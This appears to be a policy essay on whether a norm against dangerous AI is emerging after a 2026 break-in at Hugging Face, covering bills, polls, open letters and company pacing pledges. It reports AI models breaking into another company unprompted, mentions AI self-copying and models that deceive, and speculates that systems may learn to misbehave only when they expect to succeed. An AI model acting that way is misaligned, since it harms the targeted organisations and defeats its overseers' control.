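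Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

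Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) explains that the bill came out of the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) had already covered the 269-page draft of that act in June. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which proposals are developed before the window opens.

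The break-in did change what people asked for. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted the committee to take up the act in September and add language on containing models. The attorneys general, all Republicans, told OpenAI to preserve its records and called the incident "unprecedented and alarming". The leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity summoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing.

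Interest had not faded by September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of the break-in, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) suggests lawmakers were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rivals of caring more about winning than about safety.

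House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the floor by 17 September. House leaders decide which bills reach the floor, so committee approval achieves little without their support. Congress already had a poor record on technology. In 2024 a Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, with little result, and a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties.

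The White House was another obstacle, because President Trump's administration had opposed strict regulation of AI from the start. It became more assertive after Mythos appeared in April, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for about two weeks. That was the strongest restraint the American government placed on an AI company that summer, and it came before the break-in. The restraint depended on officials' worries about what the models could do and on a law written for other purposes.

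On 19 November, twenty-six members of the House formed a caucus on AI safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, found it surprising that seven were Republicans, given the administration's position. A caucus cannot pass legislation, but this one plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after each serious incident. If it does, Congress will depend less on a company's own account of what went wrong.

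By early December none of the bills in the table had become law, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described proposals on subjects from copyright to kill switches as still in committee. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, meets in January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, expects little from the bills because, in his view, technology executives help to write the rules and pay for the campaigns of the legislators who vote on them.

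It is too soon to say that the near miss has failed to produce a norm. The nuclear test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis, even though both leaders wanted one, and less than five months have passed since the break-in.

### What the polls can show

If the break-in changed public opinion, more Americans should have wanted regulation afterwards than before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a good baseline. It asked the same questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people answered both times. The second survey closed two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The table gives the results from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

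| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (not significant) |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (not significant) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 |

Two-thirds of Americans already thought the government was doing too little, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was doing too much. A politician who called for regulation in August was taking a position that had been popular since at least the winter, so its popularity is not evidence that the break-in changed public opinion.

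The alarm about Mythos and the export controls on Anthropic both came that spring, between the two surveys. They changed officials' behaviour considerably, but public opinion on regulation barely moved. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in the same months without any disaster. People can picture a large building at the end of their road more easily than a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

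The clearest way to measure the effect of the break-in would be to ask the same people the same question again. Only a fairly large effect would show up, because with samples of this size about 73 per cent would have to say "too little" before anyone could be confident that opinion had changed. Even then, the cause might be Coxon's resignation, the midterm campaign or some other event in the autumn.

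Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The 91 per cent does not show that support had jumped from Annenberg's 68 per cent, because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far. Almost anyone can favour "guardrails", including someone who thinks the existing ones are adequate.

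The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 29 per cent of heavy AI users expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54 per cent of those who had not used it in the past month. This does not prove that familiarity reduces fear, because people who like AI will use it more. Even among heavy users, 63 per cent thought the government had done too little.

Most voters wanted more regulation before the 2026 break-in and still had not got it by December, so public opinion was not what held Congress back. A larger scare might raise support in the polls a little without removing the obstacles in Washington. The break-in gave lawmakers an example to cite and a reason to act on drafts they already had. Premise 4 is too strong if it means that near misses achieve nothing, since the Cuban missile crisis helped to produce a treaty and the Hugging Face break-in led to an investigation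 and a caucus. But the premise is right that near misses are unreliable, because the public has to hear about them and then be persuaded that the escape was luck.

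## What a norm against dangerous AI would forbid, and whether one is forming

After the break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed audits, incident reports and shutdown powers. These measures would change how AI companies work, but unlike the nuclear taboo, they would not forbid any act outright. People who want a norm against dangerous AI disagree about which act it should forbid.

Some people want to forbid building superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Others worry more about companies letting their AI systems take over AI research without human oversight. Each generation of AI could then build the next faster than people could check it, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A more modest norm would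 forbid releasing a model that has failed its safety tests.

Other proposals are narrower. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN in September 2025, gives examples of uses to prohibit, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. It also lists behaviours to prohibit, such as an AI system copying itself without permission.

### How easily people could spot a breach

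A norm is hard to enforce if people can't tell when someone has broken it. The table gives a rough comparison of the candidates, with nuclear use in the first row:

| Forbidden act | Is a breach clear? | Can outsiders see it? | Can they tell who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes, at once | Nearly always |
| Building superintelligence | Perhaps only in hindsight | Not until the developer reveals or uses it | Probably, since few companies could |
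| Automating AI research without oversight | No, it is a matter of degree | No | Yes, if an insider reports it |
| Releasing a model that fails safety tests | Yes, if the tests and pass marks already exist | They see the release, but often not the results | Yes |
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Fairly | No | Yes, if it came to light |
| Letting an AI system copy itself | Fairly | Sometimes | Not always |

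Hardin's definition of superintelligence leaves open which tasks count. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI vastly more capable than humans, and a system could meet Hardin's definition without meeting that one. AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some kinds of programming and mathematics. A company could therefore approach superintelligence one task at a time, and its staff might never agree on when they had reached it.

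Legislators can use a measurable proxy for danger, such as the cost of training in the AI Kill Switch Act. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing, so a threshold that is about right one year may be too high the next.

Oversight of AI research is even harder to define, because heavy automation is already normal. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. A rule would have to specify how much more is too much, and whether an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them counts as oversight.

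Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making companies wait a fixed time before they use a new model to improve the next one. A fixed wait is much easier to check than a requirement for "oversight", but only for someone inside the company. Amodei also wants the law to place outside evaluators inside AI companies and give them access like an employee's.

The rule about failed safety tests looks clearer, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken it when the company sets the test, marks it and decides what follows. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define the risks they would treat as intolerable. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,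 reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

Limits on specific uses of AI are easier to agree on. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, nobody outside a country's command system could check what its software does, so the agreement has the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

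A norm has to bind people, so a rule about an AI system's behaviour has to become a duty on its developers. "AI must not copy itself", for example, would become a duty not to build or release a system that can. A developer could break that rule without knowing it. Even after a breach, it may be unclear who was responsible, as it was to Hugging Face when it reported its intruder to the police.

### Why "do not use the bomb" is an easier rule

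The rule against using nuclear weapons is easier to keep than a rule against dangerous AI would be, partly because violations are clear. A bomb dropped on a city is a single event that everyone can recognise, and nobody could drop one unknowingly.

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not having them, so a government can keep its arsenal and deter its enemies with it without breaking the taboo. Most proposals for AI would forbid building superintelligence at all, because the people who fear it think nobody could own it safely. Developers would have to give up the technology, along with the money and power they expect from it.

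The two rules also differ in how often they apply. A president has to resist using nuclear weapons only in a rare crisis, whereas an AI company would have to hold back in its everyday work while competitors hired its staff and courted its customers.

Outsiders could see that the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't use them in Korea, so that restraint could become a precedent. If nobody builds superintelligence in 2027, it may be because companies held back or because they didn't know how, and a record of restraint can form only if outsiders can tell which.

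Slowing down is also a matter of degree, so it invites arguments about how much is enough, which Schelling thought a rule against all nuclear use avoids. Those arguments have already begun over AI. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90, and critics demand that companies stop altogether. Stopping is the obvious focal point, but it is the option the leading companies are least willing to accept.

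### Whether to wait for a disaster

Some people who think AI is dangerous expect governments to do nothing serious until it has killed a lot of people. A few even hope for a disaster small enough to survive. They think most people change their minds about danger only after something visceral happens, and that the risk from future AI is too abstract to move anyone. Research on memory gives this view some support, as does the fact that Congress had passed none of the summer's main AI bills by early December. Mirror life is a counterexample. Specialists stopped work on it and a government withheld money because of an argument about an organism that does not exist, although hardly anyone stood to lose much by giving it up.

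A more careful case for waiting amounts to advice about timing. Campaigners who make dramatic warnings too early may lose credibility they will need later, and a weak law passed now could be hard to replace. They might do better to keep good proposals ready until politicians are paying attention. This is sensible, but they would still have to write the proposals and get to know the politicians beforehand.

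Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book written in August 2025, they argue that a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attack that people could survive. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and AI companies could blame something else. If a terrorist tricked an AI system into helping him make a biological weapon, for example, the companies might say that a smarter system would have noticed the trick. They also point out that the damage would not grow in proportion to the danger, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

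Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes there is little middle ground where a system can do something alarming on its own initiative but can't get away with it. The events of 2026 suggest there is some, because OpenAI's models broke into another company without anyone telling them to, and people found out. This was a failure of control, not misuse by a terrorist, so it bore directly on the danger they fear.

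They also expected each more serious escape to seem like old news, but July's escape led to a Senate investigation after April's drew little notice. They could fairly reply that nothing Congress has done would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Companies may also train away the reckless behavior that made these models easy to catch, leaving systems that misbehave only when they predict they will succeed.

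Another of their examples is out of date. They wrote that COVID-19 had not led governments to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak. Since then, worry about the pandemic has contributed to the US ban on federal funding for such research. The ban weakens the claim that shocks achieve nothing, but it took more than six years and applies only to federal funding.

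Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved, so they retrain it until it misbehaves less often. This is a good reason to doubt that companies would learn from a disaster how to make AI safe. It's a weaker reason to doubt that a norm would follow, because people can object to something without knowing exactly how it causes harm. Parents in the 1950s didn't need to know how strontium-90 causes cancer to want it out of their children's milk.

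Other campaigners argue that an event warns only people who can already interpret it. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care machines decided to let several thousand patients die. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows that the cause of an event can remain contested even after millions of deaths.

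This argument can explain almost any outcome, because its defenders can infer from an event's effect whether the public had been prepared for it. Preparation can also come late, as it did in the fallout protests, when many people in Britain and America learned what strontium-90 was in the same years they started to protest about it. But scientists could measure strontium in milk, and no comparable measurement would settle what an AI system had intended, so people will depend more on explanations they heard before the event. Preparation may matter most among a fairly small group, such as the legislators who already had a draft of the FRONTIER Act.

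The most hopeful argument against waiting for a catastrophe is that an AI catastrophe could kill political leaders themselves. Politicians can wait for most disasters to happen before acting because the victims will be other people. Once they understand that AI could kill them too, they should treat it as seriously as the threat of war. Supporters of this view point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that after the Second World War both superpowers said they wanted to abolish them.

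The example of the bomb supports both sides. Governments that understood the bomb before anyone had used it raced to build it, and the superpowers never agreed on how to abolish it. Leaders knew that a nuclear war could kill them, and this fear made them very reluctant to use the weapons. It did not stop them from building tens of thousands, because owning the weapons did not kill anyone.

If superintelligence is uncontrollable, building it would be enough to be fatal, and self-preservation should count against building it. But a leader who thinks that his own country's engineers could control it, and that a rival's could not, has a reason to hurry. Leaders would therefore need to understand the stakes and also believe that nobody can control superintelligence, and whether anybody can is the point on which experts disagree most.

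Even someone who expects a disaster has reason to prepare for it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a survivable disaster comes in time to help, and a 30 per cent chance that it then leads to strong rules. Waiting gives a 15 per cent chance of strong rules. Now suppose early campaigning would raise the 30 per cent to 60 per cent, and give a 10 per cent chance of strong rules if no such disaster came. The total would then be 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, but waiting would be better only if early campaigning did harm, for example by discrediting the people who give the warning.

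### What people have signed

Campaigners have not waited. Since 2023 they have published a series of joint statements:

| Date | Signatories | Request | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers and public figures | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | AI companies |
| May 2023 | Researchers and heads of AI companies | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular |
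| September 2025 | Over 300 prominent figures | International red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments |
| October 2025 | Over 50,000 people | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Governments |
| July 2026 | Over 1,000 employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development | The US government |
| September 2026 | Five state lawmakers | A joint, verifiable agreement on pace | AI companies |

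The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote the May 2023 statement on extinction to show that experts agreed there was a risk. The statement required nobody to give anything up, which helps explain why the heads of the leading companies could sign it. The pause letter published that March contained a specific demand, and no leading company met it.

The October 2025 statement was the first of these in which a very broad coalition backed a prohibition. Its supporters ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, objected that it did not explain how a ban would work. That is a fair objection to a law, but early supporters of a norm often agree that something is wrong before they agree on the details. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not really a ban but a requirement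 for adequate safety measures. If signers disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban, they have not yet agreed on the norm.

By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he signed the next statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In it, employees of the leading AI companies warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

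The wording is cautious. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Nate Soares objected that the statement made the danger sound too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits to commuters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right, but if people sign because a statement is vague, their signatures are weaker evidence of which rule they would accept.

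The names are still significant, because they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The number of signatories had grown to 1,386 in a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. But most employees did not sign. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes from shortly after publication, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind. Some of the others may not have heard of the statement before it appeared, so these figures don't show how many disagreed.

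On 3 September, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They said AI was advancing faster than governments could act, so they asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it.

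Employees ask the government to act because companies can't slow down alone. The lawmakers have passed laws of their own, but they ask companies to act because governments are too slow. A private agreement between companies could also run into competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, named antitrust as one of the obstacles to a slowdown.

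Governments have been slower still to respond to the call for red lines. Its organisers wanted a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing governments before the end of 2026, followed by work towards a treaty. In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The organisers had found wide agreement on which dangers mattered, but neither they nor the governments had settled exactly what to prohibit.

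### What the companies have done

Signing a statement costs little, so what companies give up is better evidence of a norm.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety and another signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A norm against releasing unsafe models would require this decision, which presumably cost OpenAI some sales. Anthropic had also held back a model earlier in the year because the model was skilled at finding software flaws.

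OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. The Senate was investigating it, and customers would not want a model that deceived them. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That does not breach the norm if the new model passed its tests, but it shows that the norm does little to slow the race, because a company can obey it and still release stronger and stronger models.

For a few weeks that summer, it looked as though AI companies might be slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. Releases soon resumed, and a quiet month may only mean that nobody has a new model ready.

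Then, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his general position within nine hours. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had not joined the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale was a bigger sacrifice than posting online, but it did not commit OpenAI to developing AI more slowly.

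Anthropic gave the first numbers on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promised that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh adds in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying an early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable public model, only three weeks before.

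Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might lead to extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models could continue the research during each wait, and some of the waiting time might overlap with testing the company would have done anyway.

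Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree about more than the length of a delay, since Amodei believes that careful companies can make AI safe while they build it, and Lifland doubts that anyone will learn how within a year or two.

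The act of restraint with the most serious consequences for a company was a limit on particular uses of AI. Early in 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract that ruled out using its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It refused to drop those limits, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their companies to keep the same limits. Anthropic suffered for its refusal, and people at rival companies treated that refusal as a standard for others. This is closer to the beginning of a norm than anything the companies have done about superintelligence, but it doesn't restrict how powerful their models become.

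### Whether a slowdown would serve the leading companies

The companies calling for a slowdown are already ahead, and some people suspect that this is why they want one. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call was either another bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules in their own favour, or an election stunt.

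The suspicion is reasonable. A rich company can afford expensive audits and licences more easily than a start-up can, and an agreement to slow down together could protect the leading companies from one another. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced its waiting period, so investors apparently did not expect the wait to hurt the company much. This is weak evidence for the suspicion, though, since it covers only one morning and investors may simply have liked the prospect of fewer accidents.

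Whether a rule favours the leaders depends on what it restricts. A licence that costs every developer the same amount is hardest on small ones, whereas a limit on models that advance the frontier applies mainly to the leading companies and gives the others time to catch up. Amodei has also argued that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that, although an essay does not prove what the company's lobbyists do.

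Self-interest would not make a slowdown a bad idea. DuPont had substitutes to sell when governments restricted CFCs, and the restrictions still helped the ozone layer. But an accusation of self-interest can damage a norm even if it is unfair, because people are less willing to condemn a breach if they think the rule exists to protect somebody's profits. Sacks's own test is a good one, and so far Anthropic has passed only a small part of it.

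### The stage the norm has reached

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, a norm against dangerous AI is still emerging. It has many norm entrepreneurs, with organisations, money and famous supporters. They have also found a description of the problem that others will adopt. Many people who would never have signed a call to "stop" or "pause" signed one about "pacing".

AI companies have begun to justify themselves as well, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as evidence of a norm. Amodei explains at length why he won't stop building AI. He says that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are too great to give up, much as the United States explained why it needed landmines in Korea. These explanations are only modest evidence, because companies had commercial and political reasons to reassure people that autumn, but a few years earlier they would hardly have needed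 to explain themselves.

In a cascade, by contrast, companies would slow down to protect their reputations, even without a law or a promise from their rivals. Amodei describes a mechanism that might eventually produce this. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to race too. Hiring may spread better testing or security, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to let its rivals overtake it.

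The heads of four leading American developers have endorsed a slower pace. If no other actors mattered, the norm might seem well past its tipping point, but their agreement largely depends on what others do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude among Chinese AI developers, although one of them, Z.ai, has signed the call for red lines, as have several leading Chinese scientists.

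Among the leading American companies, the most established candidate norm is not releasing a model that fails its tests, because at least one of them has given up a planned product for it. Two great powers support the agreement to keep nuclear launches under human control, but outsiders cannot check whether they comply. The prohibition on superintelligence has many supporters, but no leading developer has stopped trying to build superintelligence. None of these norms is a taboo yet, because the companies still weigh each month of delay against the lead they might lose, and people who hold a taboo do not make that calculation.
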